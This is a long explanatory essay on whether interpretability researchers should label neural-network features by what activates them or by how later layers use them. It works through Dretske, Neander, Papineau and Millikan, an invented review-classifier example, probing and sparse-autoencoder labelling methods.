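# Should interpretability define a feature by what downstream computation does with it?

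## Features, probes and the question of what they mean

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network rather than its outward behaviour. Researchers in the field attach meanings to parts of the network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), for example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found an element inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text or an image refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, and labelled it accordingly.

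Researchers disagree about what makes a label like that correct. On some accounts it depends on what causes the element to become active (upstream), and on others it depends on what the rest of the network does once the element is active (downstream). Philosophers have argued over much the same choice since the 1980s, using animal signals and brain states as their cases. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers can use that literature to improve their methods.

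### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes the result on. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an *activation*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the process as a recursion. The input is *a*₀, layer *l* applies a transformation *f*ₗ to produce the activation *a*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*a*ₗ₋₁), and the last activation is the output. The input can affect the output only through the activation at every layer in between, so each of these activations has computation upstream and downstream of it.

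A single number in the list is a *unit*, which many papers call a neuron. An activation with 1,000 units is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of units. Researchers came to prefer directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network can have more meaningful directions than units by letting the directions overlap slightly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call this a hypothesis for large language models.

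A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations in one layer of a network. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a prediction. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the property is decodable from that layer. The probe is separate from the network, which does not use its output.

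A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its corresponding direction and adds the results to approximate the original activation. Training penalises the reconstruction error and also the size of the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers have to choose a property before they train a probe, but they label an autoencoder's directions after training it.

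The bridge element came from a dictionary of about 34 million elements. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionary may therefore leave out a fair amount of what the layer computes.

Two other techniques change an activation during computation and let the later layers run on the changed version. Researchers *ablate* a direction *w* by replacing the activation *a* with *a* − (*a*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*, which removes the component along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. They *steer* the model by replacing *a* with *a* + α*v*, which adds or strengthens a component along *v*, with α setting the strength. A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, such as prompts that a model refuses and matched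 prompts that it complies with. If adding *v* makes the model refuse more, the direction has some causal influence on refusal.

### Two uses of "feature"

Interpretability researchers call what they find with these methods *features*, but they use the word both for things inside the network and for properties of the input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams 2024) quotes examples of both uses from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) describe features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) instead use the word mostly for something in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, and occasionally for a neuron or a direction.

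The word "feature" is still ambiguous. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features as attributes of the input in traditional machine learning and as internal properties of the model in interpretability. But *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), an interpretability paper, defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and uses "feature vector" for the direction inside the network. Even researchers who use the internal sense differ over which internal thing they mean. Joshi and colleagues list single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a particular task).

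Williams's remedy is a distinction from philosophy of mind between the *vehicle*, which is the internal state that does the representing, and the *content*, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Whether an image model represents dogs or only fluffy things is a question about content, and whether it uses single units or directions to do so is a question about vehicles. Here, *feature* always means a unit, direction or dictionary element inside the model that someone takes to stand for something. Whatever is in the input is called a *property* of the input.

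That wording leaves open whether the feature really stands for anything, but some definitions do not. Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and treat its meaning as a matter for further evidence. A direction that tracks a concept perfectly but has no effect on later computation is therefore a feature under Joshi and colleagues' definition but not under Barez and colleagues'. The choice of definition can thus settle part of the dispute about meaning without argument.

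A commenter on Williams's post thought the confusion between model and world was easier to tolerate, and saw a subtler contrast between features that researchers find by their local statistics and features they find by their effect on the whole computation. Templeton and colleagues checked their examples in both ways. They asked whether the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and had another language model grade samples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also asked whether changing the feature's strength produces relevant behaviour downstream. When both checks support the same label, researchers don't have to decide which one determines the feature's meaning.

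### An invented example: the review classifier

Only a case where the two checks disagree can show what difference the decision makes. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A classifier sorts product reviews into complaints and non-complaints. Of the 1,000 reviews it reads, 300 are complaints. One hidden unit fires on exactly the 200 reviews that contain repeated exclamation marks, of which 160 are complaints and 40 come from delighted customers. When the unit fires, later layers raise the review's complaint score.

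| | Complaint | Not a complaint | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit fires (repeated exclamation marks) | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unit silent | 140 | 660 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A probe on the same layer can also recover the hour at which the customer wrote the review, but no later layer uses that information. Real networks can also contain unused information. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that downstream computation never uses.

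The example raises three questions.

- Does the unit mean "exclamation marks" or "complaint"?
- Are the 40 delighted reviews errors on the unit's part?
- Does the layer represent the hour?

Two competent researchers could easily label the unit differently. One reads the reviews that make it fire, finds repeated exclamation marks in all of them, and labels it "exclamation marks". The other steers the unit, sees complaint scores rise, and labels it "complaint". Neither has made an experimental error. The exclamation marks match the unit's firing perfectly, while complaints match it only in part (the share of complaints rises from 30% to 80% when the unit fires), but the later layers use the firing as evidence of a complaint.

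Whether the 40 cases are errors depends on what the unit means. If it means "exclamation marks", it was right all 40 times, and any error lies in how later layers used it. If it means "complaint", it was wrong about 40 happy customers, and there is a further question of whether its inactivity on 140 complaints was also an error or simply represented nothing. Neither reading settles whether the classifier got those reviews wrong, since other units may outweigh this one.

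Room for error matters because many philosophers consider the ability to misrepresent essential to representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the belief that today is sunny, which must be false on days that aren't sunny. If a theory counts everything that ever triggers a state as part of its content, the state can never misrepresent. Philosophers discuss this difficulty as part of the disjunction problem.

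The hour example raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether there is any representation at all. The encyclopedia entry separates the question of why a state has any content from the question of why it has one content rather than another. Asking whether the unit represents exclamation marks or complaint assumes that it represents something.

Joshi and colleagues consider a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. They argue that the probe's success supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there. This rule about evidence will not persuade someone who thinks that representing a property just is carrying decodable information about it, so it needs support from a theory of content.

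### Producers, consumers and the views to come

The theories divide over two roles, *producer* and *consumer*, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan named in the 1980s. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) explains them with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkey that gives the call is the producer, and the monkey that hears it and takes cover is the consumer. One animal can contain both. In a visual system, a mechanism that detects edges produces a state, and a mechanism that assembles whole objects consumes it.

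In the review classifier, the producer of the unit's firing is the computation that runs from the text of the review up to the unit. The exclamation marks are what this computation responds to, not the producer. The consumer is the set of later layers that take the firing as input and raise the complaint score. These roles depend on which state is under discussion, because a layer that consumes one state produces the next. Information about the hour has a producer, since some earlier computation put it into the activation, but it has no consumer. The researcher's probe does not count as one because it is not part of the classifier.

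Many of the theories also rely on *function*, in the biologist's sense of what a part is supposed to do. The most widely held account among these theorists is that a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured parts of that type. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it no longer can. Function therefore sets a standard that a part can fail to meet. In a neural network, the obvious candidate for the selection process is training.

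The main positions are these:

- Producer-side accounts fix a state's content by what causes the state or correlates with it, and most naturally read the unit as "repeated exclamation marks".
- Consumer-side accounts fix content by what later computation uses the state for, which makes the unit mean "complaint"; *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to downstream consumers in this spirit when it considers what could give a network's states determinate content.
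- Some theorists of signalling games, which are mathematical models of a sender and a receiver, give every signal two contents: an informational one, made up of the probabilities of the states of the world given the signal, and a functional one, made up of the states that explain why the two parties keep using the signal as they do.
- Accounts that require both ends ascribe content only where a state has suitable causes and suitable uses, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) comes close to this when it ties content, at least in some cases, to a state's whole causal role in an abstract model of the computation.
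- Pluralists decline to choose a single definition, on the ground that a researcher who wants to know what a layer gives away and a researcher who wants to know why the classifier reached its verdict need different notions of meaning.

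## The producer-side view: a feature means what makes it active

Producer-side theories start from natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire, and a fuel gauge carries information about the tank, because each depends on what it indicates. On a producer-side view, a feature in a neural network gets its content in much the same way, so researchers should find out what the feature means by looking at what makes it active.

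### Dretske on information and indication

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave this idea an exact form in a 1981 book, which he condensed in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. For simple mechanisms that know nothing, *k* drops out. The reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if, given that reading, it is certain that some is left.

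Certainty looks far too strict a requirement, but Dretske has three reasons for it:

- If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that *s* is *F* (probability 0.91) and the information that *s* is *G* (probability 0.91) without carrying the information that *s* is both.
- Information would leak away in copying. Two links that each pass the 0.9 test can form a chain that fails it.
- Any lower threshold seems arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

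An obvious objection to requiring certainty is that nothing in the real world is certain. Dretske replies by holding some conditions fixed. For example, a voltmeter carries information about voltage on the assumption that its spring has not weakened. He calls these assumptions channel conditions and admits that choosing them is partly pragmatic. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes still thought the certainty requirement was a mistake, though not one that undermined the whole project.

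The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even when both are at 72°F.

Under this definition, the unit's firing in the review classifier carries the information that a review has repeated exclamation marks, because every review that makes the unit fire has them. Only 80% of those reviews are complaints, so the firing does not carry the information that the review is a complaint. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that some theorists require only that a signal make something more likely. The firing makes a complaint more likely, so it does carry that information under this looser definition.

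Even on the strict definition, a signal carries many pieces of information at once. A signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and the unit's firing also carries the information that the review contains punctuation. Dretske thinks a system recognises something only when it discards the surplus. A picture of an apple carries the information that it is an apple along with its colour, size and surroundings, while a statement that it is an apple leaves out those details. By this test, the classifier's whole activation resembles the picture, and the single unit, which fires whether the review is long or short, is closer to the statement.

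Representations can be false, but on this definition no signal carries false information, so carrying information cannot be the same as representing. In work from 1986 and 1988, Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Indicating is roughly the 1981 relation without the reference to knowledge. On the later view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, states of a type represent *C* if some process such as learning recruited them for indicating *C* and for causing a bodily movement. So Dretske's mature theory uses a downstream effect to help explain why the system has the state, but the content is still what the state indicates.

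### The review classifier in bits

In real networks a probability of exactly 1 is rare, and a graded measure is more practical. The usual choice is *mutual information*: the average amount by which learning the unit's state reduces uncertainty about a property. For a yes-or-no property with probability *p*, the uncertainty (or entropy) in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

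A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. For the classifier's 1,000 reviews, the calculation runs as follows.

| | Repeated exclamation marks | Complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all reviews | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty before looking at the unit | *H*(0.20) = 0.72 | *H*(0.30) = 0.88 |
| Uncertainty left when the unit fires (200 reviews) | 0 | *H*(160/200) = 0.72 |
| Uncertainty left when the unit is silent (800 reviews) | 0 | *H*(140/800) = 0.67 |
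| Average uncertainty left | 0 | 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.68 |
| Information carried by the unit | 0.72 bits | 0.20 bits |

Knowing whether the unit fires removes all the uncertainty about exclamation marks and roughly 23% of it about complaints. On a purely informational account, "exclamation marks" is therefore the better label. No other label could score higher, because a two-state unit that fires a fifth of the time can carry at most 0.72 bits about anything.

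One reason not to rely too heavily on these numbers comes from Dretske, who points out that communication theory averages *how much* information signals carry, but nobody can average *what* they carry. We can use bits to rank labels that someone has already proposed, but not to come up with the labels.

The numbers also depend on the sample. Suppose the 40 delighted customers had never written in. The unit would then carry about 0.34 bits about complaints and 0.65 about exclamation marks, so the gap would shrink. Every review that made the unit fire would now be a complaint, so if the connection were no accident, the firing would also carry the information, in Dretske's strict sense, that the review is a complaint. Yet nothing inside the network would have changed. To choose between properties that occur together, a theory needs something beyond the statistics of the sample.

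### Neander on what the producer is supposed to respond to

Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, looks for that something in the producer's function. She says a mechanism *responds* to a thing when the thing causes it to do something. Selection can favour a mechanism because it responds in this way, and the mechanism then has what Neander calls a *response function*. For example, an animal that secretes melatonin when the light dims will do better than one that secretes it at random.

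According to Martinez's review of *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander's core definition covers sensory and perceptual states but not beliefs or desires. Such a state has the content "there's *C*" if and only if the system that produces it has the function of producing states of that type in response to *C*-type events, "in virtue of their C-ness".

The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark things moving past its eyes, most of which are edible insects. Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, not food, because the frog's visual system has no causal sensitivity to nutritional value. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, so the system cannot have the function of responding to food as such.

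This producer-side account still needs downstream effects. Frogs have the mechanism because it started a movement that fed their ancestors. If the visual state had never led to anything useful, selection would not have preserved the response, and the mechanism would have no function. Use helps explain why the mechanism has a function, and what the mechanism responds to then determines the content. On this view, the fact that the small dark things were usually nutritious belongs to the evolutionary background, not to what the state represents.

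The same reasoning applies to the classifier if training counts as selection. Training kept the computation that makes the unit fire because the firing improved the complaint score. That computation responds to exclamation marks, whoever writes them, so the unit means "exclamation marks". The link between exclamation marks and complaints explains only why training kept the response.

This result does not depend on the 0.72 bits, because Neander counts one event as carrying information about another when the second causes the first. Martinez suggests calling the theory causal rather than informational. He also doubts one of its steps, since a gland can have the function of producing melatonin at night without the melatonin having the function of carrying information about the time. The melatonin's job may just be to cause sleepiness. Similarly, the classifier's unit may have no job beyond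 raising the complaint score.

Many features are graded, with strengths from zero upwards, and Neander adds a clause for graded states. A system can have the function of producing a whole range of states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the things represented. This gives content even to a state that never occurred during selection. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that the content may be indeterminate. They imagine an acceleration sensor with five states. Selection has fixed the meanings of the first, second and fifth, but because the mirroring may be distorted, several meanings fit the other two equally well. A similar problem seems to arise when researchers steer a feature to a strength it never reached in training.

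### How researchers label features

Most automatic labelling of features looks for a link between a feature's activity and some property of the input, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, observe. The approach goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 write and score a description of every neuron in the older model GPT-2. The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built for sparse autoencoders has these steps:

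1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Show them to a language model, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give a scoring model the description and other passages, some of which make the feature active and some of which don't, and ask it to tell them apart.

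The scoring task comes in several forms. In *simulation*, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at every token. In *detection*, it judges only whether a passage contains any active token, and in *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones. When Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions, fuzzing agreed best (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

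Suppose a researcher ran detection on the review classifier's unit, using 100 reviews that make it fire and 100 that don't. A perfect scorer would get all 200 right with the label "repeated exclamation marks", but only about 81% right with the label "complaint" (80 of the reviews that make the unit fire, and 82 or 83 of the others). "Complaint" would score lower no matter what the later layers do when the unit fires, because detection doesn't test those layers. So a high score is good evidence about what makes a feature active, but it cannot be evidence that what makes the feature active determines its meaning.

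Templeton and colleagues ran a simpler model-graded check in May 2024, covering about 1,000 cases of activity for each of four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one. The strongest cases all fitted their labels well. Weaker ones fitted less well, and the bridge feature was weakly active for other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

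The researchers examined another feature by varying the input. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, which suggested that it detected typos in Python. But it was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme and on division by zero, and it was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. This evidence was all producer-side, and the researchers noted that it showed only what the feature responds to. They tested its effects on behaviour separately.

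All this measures *specificity*, whether the label fits when the feature is active. *Sensitivity*, whether the feature is active whenever the label fits, is harder to check, and Templeton and colleagues largely left it open. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling a feature's activating examples, and counted how often the feature became active on them. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-back real examples, so the failures were not due to poor passages. A feature that everyone would label "harmful requests" may therefore be inactive on many harmful requests,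 in which case the label is too broad even by producer-side standards.

Researchers in 2026 still label features much as they did in 2023, but with harder tests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models write feature descriptions and test each other's on articles that neither saw when writing. The harder negative examples are passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the scorer give a band of activation strength rather than a yes or no. Some systems also revise their own labels, such as the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), which generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about a feature.

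Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it and check whether the feature becomes active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was "third-person singular verbs" but which stayed inactive on text written to fit that label. The feature responded instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. Labels on Neuronpedia, a public browser for such features, can be wrong in this way, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses them only as a cross-check.

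Researchers also have to decide how much of the input counts as what makes a feature active, because the producer-side view doesn't specify it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), where each feature has one value for a whole 128-token passage, prompts for a topic, style or intent and forbids searching for a trigger token. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), where features are active on particular tokens, instructs the judge not to reward descriptions of the whole sentence's topic. Both choices suit the features in question.

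Probes also fit the producer-side view, with the researcher choosing the property in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein take successful probes as evidence that language models meet the informational condition on representation. Their main case is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

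### The case for the view

The practical argument is that anyone who can record activations can check a producer-side label without altering the model's internal states. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs about $200. The evidence also comes from states that the model reaches when it processes real text, which is often not true of steering. When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum strength, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a result may reveal little about the feature's ordinary role. Recorded correlations don't separate a cause from whatever accompanies it, but a researcher can often do so by editing the input, as with the code errors.

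A producer-side label also doesn't depend on how many consumers a state has. Suppose the company that runs the review classifier adds a second output, which estimates how enthusiastic a customer is, and the layers behind it raise that score when the same unit fires. Someone who defines the unit by its downstream use must now say that it means both "complaint" and "enthusiasm", or find a reason to prefer one. On the producer-side view, it still means "exclamation marks", so a researcher can label a feature once and use the label to study each of its consumers. This argument works best for the purely informational version of the view. If the response has a function only because of its effects, as Neander holds, then changing the consumers can at least change why the network keeps it.

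One philosophical argument for the producer-side view is that producer-side content explains what a system can tell apart. Paul Pietroski's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves imaginary colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy it, and climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On a producer-side reading the brain state means "red", while on a consumer-side reading it means "no snorf here". If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu will walk straight towards it, as the "red" reading predicts. On the "no snorf here" reading, they are making a mistake that they have no means of noticing.

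The classifier's 40 delighted customers are like the red flag. From the label "exclamation marks", a researcher can predict that the unit will fire for them and that the network cannot use this unit alone to distinguish them from angry customers. That is a strong reason to use the label when trying to predict where a classifier will fail.

How far does this support a theory of meaning, rather than a useful way of labelling? Neander argues that content should rest on information and function because cognitive science explains perception by functions for processing information. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that such functions could exist without being enough for representation, and that representation might also arise in other ways. I think their reply applies equally to interpretability. Researchers label features from inputs partly because doing so takes few resources, and the success of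 this practice shows that features have causes we can describe.

There is some evidence that the labels describe more than what activates a feature. Templeton and colleagues wrote their labels from activating text alone, and the effects of steering matched them, but these were chosen cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that mention a concept from the claim that it has the matching causal role. Paulo and colleagues cite that work as showing that the usual scores poorly predict the effects of intervening on a neuron.

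### Everything correlates with many things

The standard objection is that a feature's activity correlates with too many things. Reviews with repeated exclamation marks probably also have more capital letters, shorter sentences and more extreme star ratings. If a feature means whatever its activity correlates with, then a feature that is active on repeated exclamation marks also means all of these. The problem is worse for a whole activation, which may preserve nearly everything about the input.

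One reply is to keep only the property about which the feature carries the most information. In the classifier, this rules out "complaint" and any other loose correlate, but it tends to pick out causes that are too close to the feature. By the data-processing inequality, if *C* affects *R* only through *Q*, then *R* carries at least as much information about *Q* as about *C*. The exclamation marks affect the unit only through the previous layer, so the unit carries at least as much information about that layer's activation as about the text. Nobody wants every label to just describe the state of the previous layer.

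A system's function can settle which cause a state represents. Under Neander's *distality principle*, a state represents *C* rather than *Q* if the system has the function of responding to *C* by responding to *Q*, and not the other way round. We respond to cows by responding to the light they reflect, not the other way round, so the content is the cow. Likewise, the classifier responds to exclamation marks through its earlier layers, so the unit means "exclamation marks".

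But a customer's annoyance causes the exclamation marks, much as the cow causes the pattern of light, so one could say that the network responds to annoyance by responding to punctuation. That brings back something close to "complaint" or, given the 40 delighted customers, "strong feeling". Neander's frog does not face quite this problem, because being nutritious does not cause an insect to look small and dark. Neander could answer that the network is sensitive only to the marks as such. Martinez argues, however, that causal claims of this kind shift with context, and that in some contexts it is proper to say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. So function does narrow the possible labels, but in the classifier it may not narrow them to one.

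Probes face a more technical version of this objection. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe may then succeed by doing the computation itself. With Othello-GPT, for example, a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activation, learn the rules of the game during its own training, and use them to work out the board.

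The producer-side response is to limit the probe, and Hewitt and Liang found a way to measure whether the limits are tight enough. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they built a *control task* in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of the 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. Because the tags are random, the model can't have learned them, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the probe's accuracy on parts of speech and its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

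| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes are nearly tied. On the control task, the large probe learns almost as well from random tags as from real ones, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. In a related task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes but did not help consistently.

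Selectivity can reverse a conclusion about which layer is the better source of information about a property. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Their method makes the claim that a layer carries information about a property somewhat less arbitrary, but the claim is still about what a simple classifier can recover. The network's later layers may use something else from the same activation.

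## The consumer-side view: a feature means what later computation uses it for

On a consumer-side view, what a feature means depends on how later layers use it. Probes and labels written from activating texts leave those layers out. Philosophers developed this view to explain animal signals and mental states, and some interpretability researchers later reached a similar one while working on the practical problem of how to divide an activation into features.

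### Papineau and the vervet's alarm call

Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that hears the leopard call runs up a tree, one that hears the eagle call looks up, and one that hears the snake call looks down. Papineau argues from these responses to what the calls mean, in steps that he applies to representations generally:

1. A consumer responds to a state *R* with some behaviour *B*. Monkeys respond to the eagle call by looking up.
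2. The consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end *E*, in this case survival.
3. *B* leads to *E* if some condition *C* holds. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle about.
4. The producer therefore has the function of producing *R* when *C* holds, since this lets the consumer achieve its end.
5. So *R* represents *C*, and the call means "eagle".

This argument does not depend on what usually causes the call. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the vervets' eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because vervets gain nothing from looking up at a cloud.

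Selection could produce such a jumpy animal. Suppose a monkey loses *c* in fitness by glancing upwards unnecessarily and *L* by ignoring a real eagle. Selection then favours calling whenever the probability of an eagle is above *c*/*L*. If *L* is a thousand times *c*, selection could favour a call that is a false alarm well over 900 times in 1,000. On Dretske's strict definition, this call does not carry the information that there is an eagle, but on Papineau's theory it means that there is an eagle.

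In the review classifier, *R* is the unit's firing and *B* is the rise in the complaint score. If the later layers' purpose is to sort reviews correctly (which assumes that training can give them a purpose), the rise serves that purpose when the review is a complaint. So the unit means "complaint", and the 40 delighted customers are like the clouds.

Papineau thinks his theory preserves part of the everyday idea that meaning depends on interpretation. If interpreting a state meant having a thought about it, that thought would need its own interpretation, and so on without end. He avoids this regress by treating interpretation as action: a monkey interprets the call as "eagle" by doing what is appropriate when an eagle is near. By this standard, only the later layers can interpret a feature in the sense that gives it content, so a researcher who labels the feature has not done so.

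Most layers in a network pass numbers to other layers rather than acting on the world. Papineau allows for this with the example of edge detectors in the visual system. Their output represents edges because the mechanism that assembles objects treats it in a way that suits edges. That mechanism's output in turn represents objects because a later mechanism treats it in a way that suits objects. Each state's content depends on the next consumer's purpose, so the chain has to end in some kind of behaviour or in a network's output.

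Papineau's earlier theory started from desires. A desire has the biological purpose of producing some effect, and that effect is its content. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If I go to the fridge because I want food, I am acting on the belief that there is food in the fridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau now treats this theory as a special case of the producer-consumer theory.

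One difficulty with the earlier theory also applies to networks. An action always depends on more than one belief; I also need to be right about where the fridge is, for example. Papineau's solution is to find the success conditions of whole sets of beliefs, then work out what each belief contributes by comparing sets that contain it. A neural network's output likewise depends on many features at once, so nobody can find the success condition of one feature from a single output. They would have to compare many inputs on which that feature combines with different features.

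### Millikan's version

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory rests on two claims. First, every representation is a message from a producer to one or more consumers, and selection or learning has designed them to cooperate. Second, each message belongs to a set of possible messages, which must map systematically onto states of the world for the consumer to do its job in what Millikan calls the "Normal" way.

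"Normal", with a capital N, refers to how consumers did their job on the past occasions that explain why such consumers still exist, rather than to what usually happens. To find what the eagle call means on this theory, we look at the occasions when responding to the call kept vervets alive and so helped to preserve the response, and ask which match between calls and the world explains why responding helped. On those occasions, an eagle was near the caller at the time of the call. So a call at a given place and time means that there is an eagle there and then, however many calls have been false alarms.

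The mapping can be richer than this. A honeybee returning from a source of nectar performs a dance that includes a straight run, whose length and direction guide the other bees' flight. Longer runs correspond to more distant nectar. The rule that links dances to places gives a content to every possible dance, including one that no bee has performed before. A similar rule could apply to a feature that varies in strength. If later layers raise the complaint score in proportion to the feature's activation, and they succeed when stronger activation goes with angrier customers, the rule would assign a degree of anger to each strength.

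Millikan's theory requires the producer and consumer of a signal to cooperate. Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, argues that many animal signals don't involve the kind of cooperation she needs, so her theory fails to account for their content. The requirement seems easier to meet in neural networks, because training usually adjusts the earlier and later layers together to reduce the same error, whereas a predator and its prey have conflicting interests.

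### Why use rather than cause?

Millikan argued in 1989 that something is a representation only if a consumer uses it as one. She thought that if its content came from somewhere else, a state could qualify as a representation without representing anything, which would be nonsense. But as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a theory can avoid this result by requiring that a representation have both a use and a suitable history of production. Dretske's mature theory requires both. Millikan's argument supports the claim that some use is necessary, which counts against the idea that the review classifier represents the hour. It doesn't help us choose between "exclamation marks" and "complaint", since the unit's firing has a use on either reading.

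She also objects to the idea that a signal can have the function of carrying information. A thing's function is one of its effects, but whether a signal carries information depends on how the signal came about, which can't be one of its effects. This is a good argument against giving the signal itself an informational function. It has less force against Neander, who assigns the function to the mechanism that produces the signal. A mechanism can have the function of responding to exclamation marks, because responding is something it does.

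The consumer-side view has a clearer advantage on the problem of causes that are too close. A purely informational theory needs an extra principle to rule out the previous layer's activation as what a unit represents. On Millikan's theory, what the unit represents depends on what explains the later layers' success. When raising the complaint score led to a correct verdict, it did so because the customer was complaining, whatever the previous layer's activation was.

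However, Millikan's theory risks making contents too specific. Looking up saves a monkey only if the eagle is hungry and the monkey has time to hide, so the theory might imply that the call means "hungry eagle, still some way off". Millikan replies to cases like this that a content can be that specific only if the producer is sensitive to something that carries the specific information. The callers can't tell a hungry eagle from a well-fed one, so the call's content doesn't include hunger.

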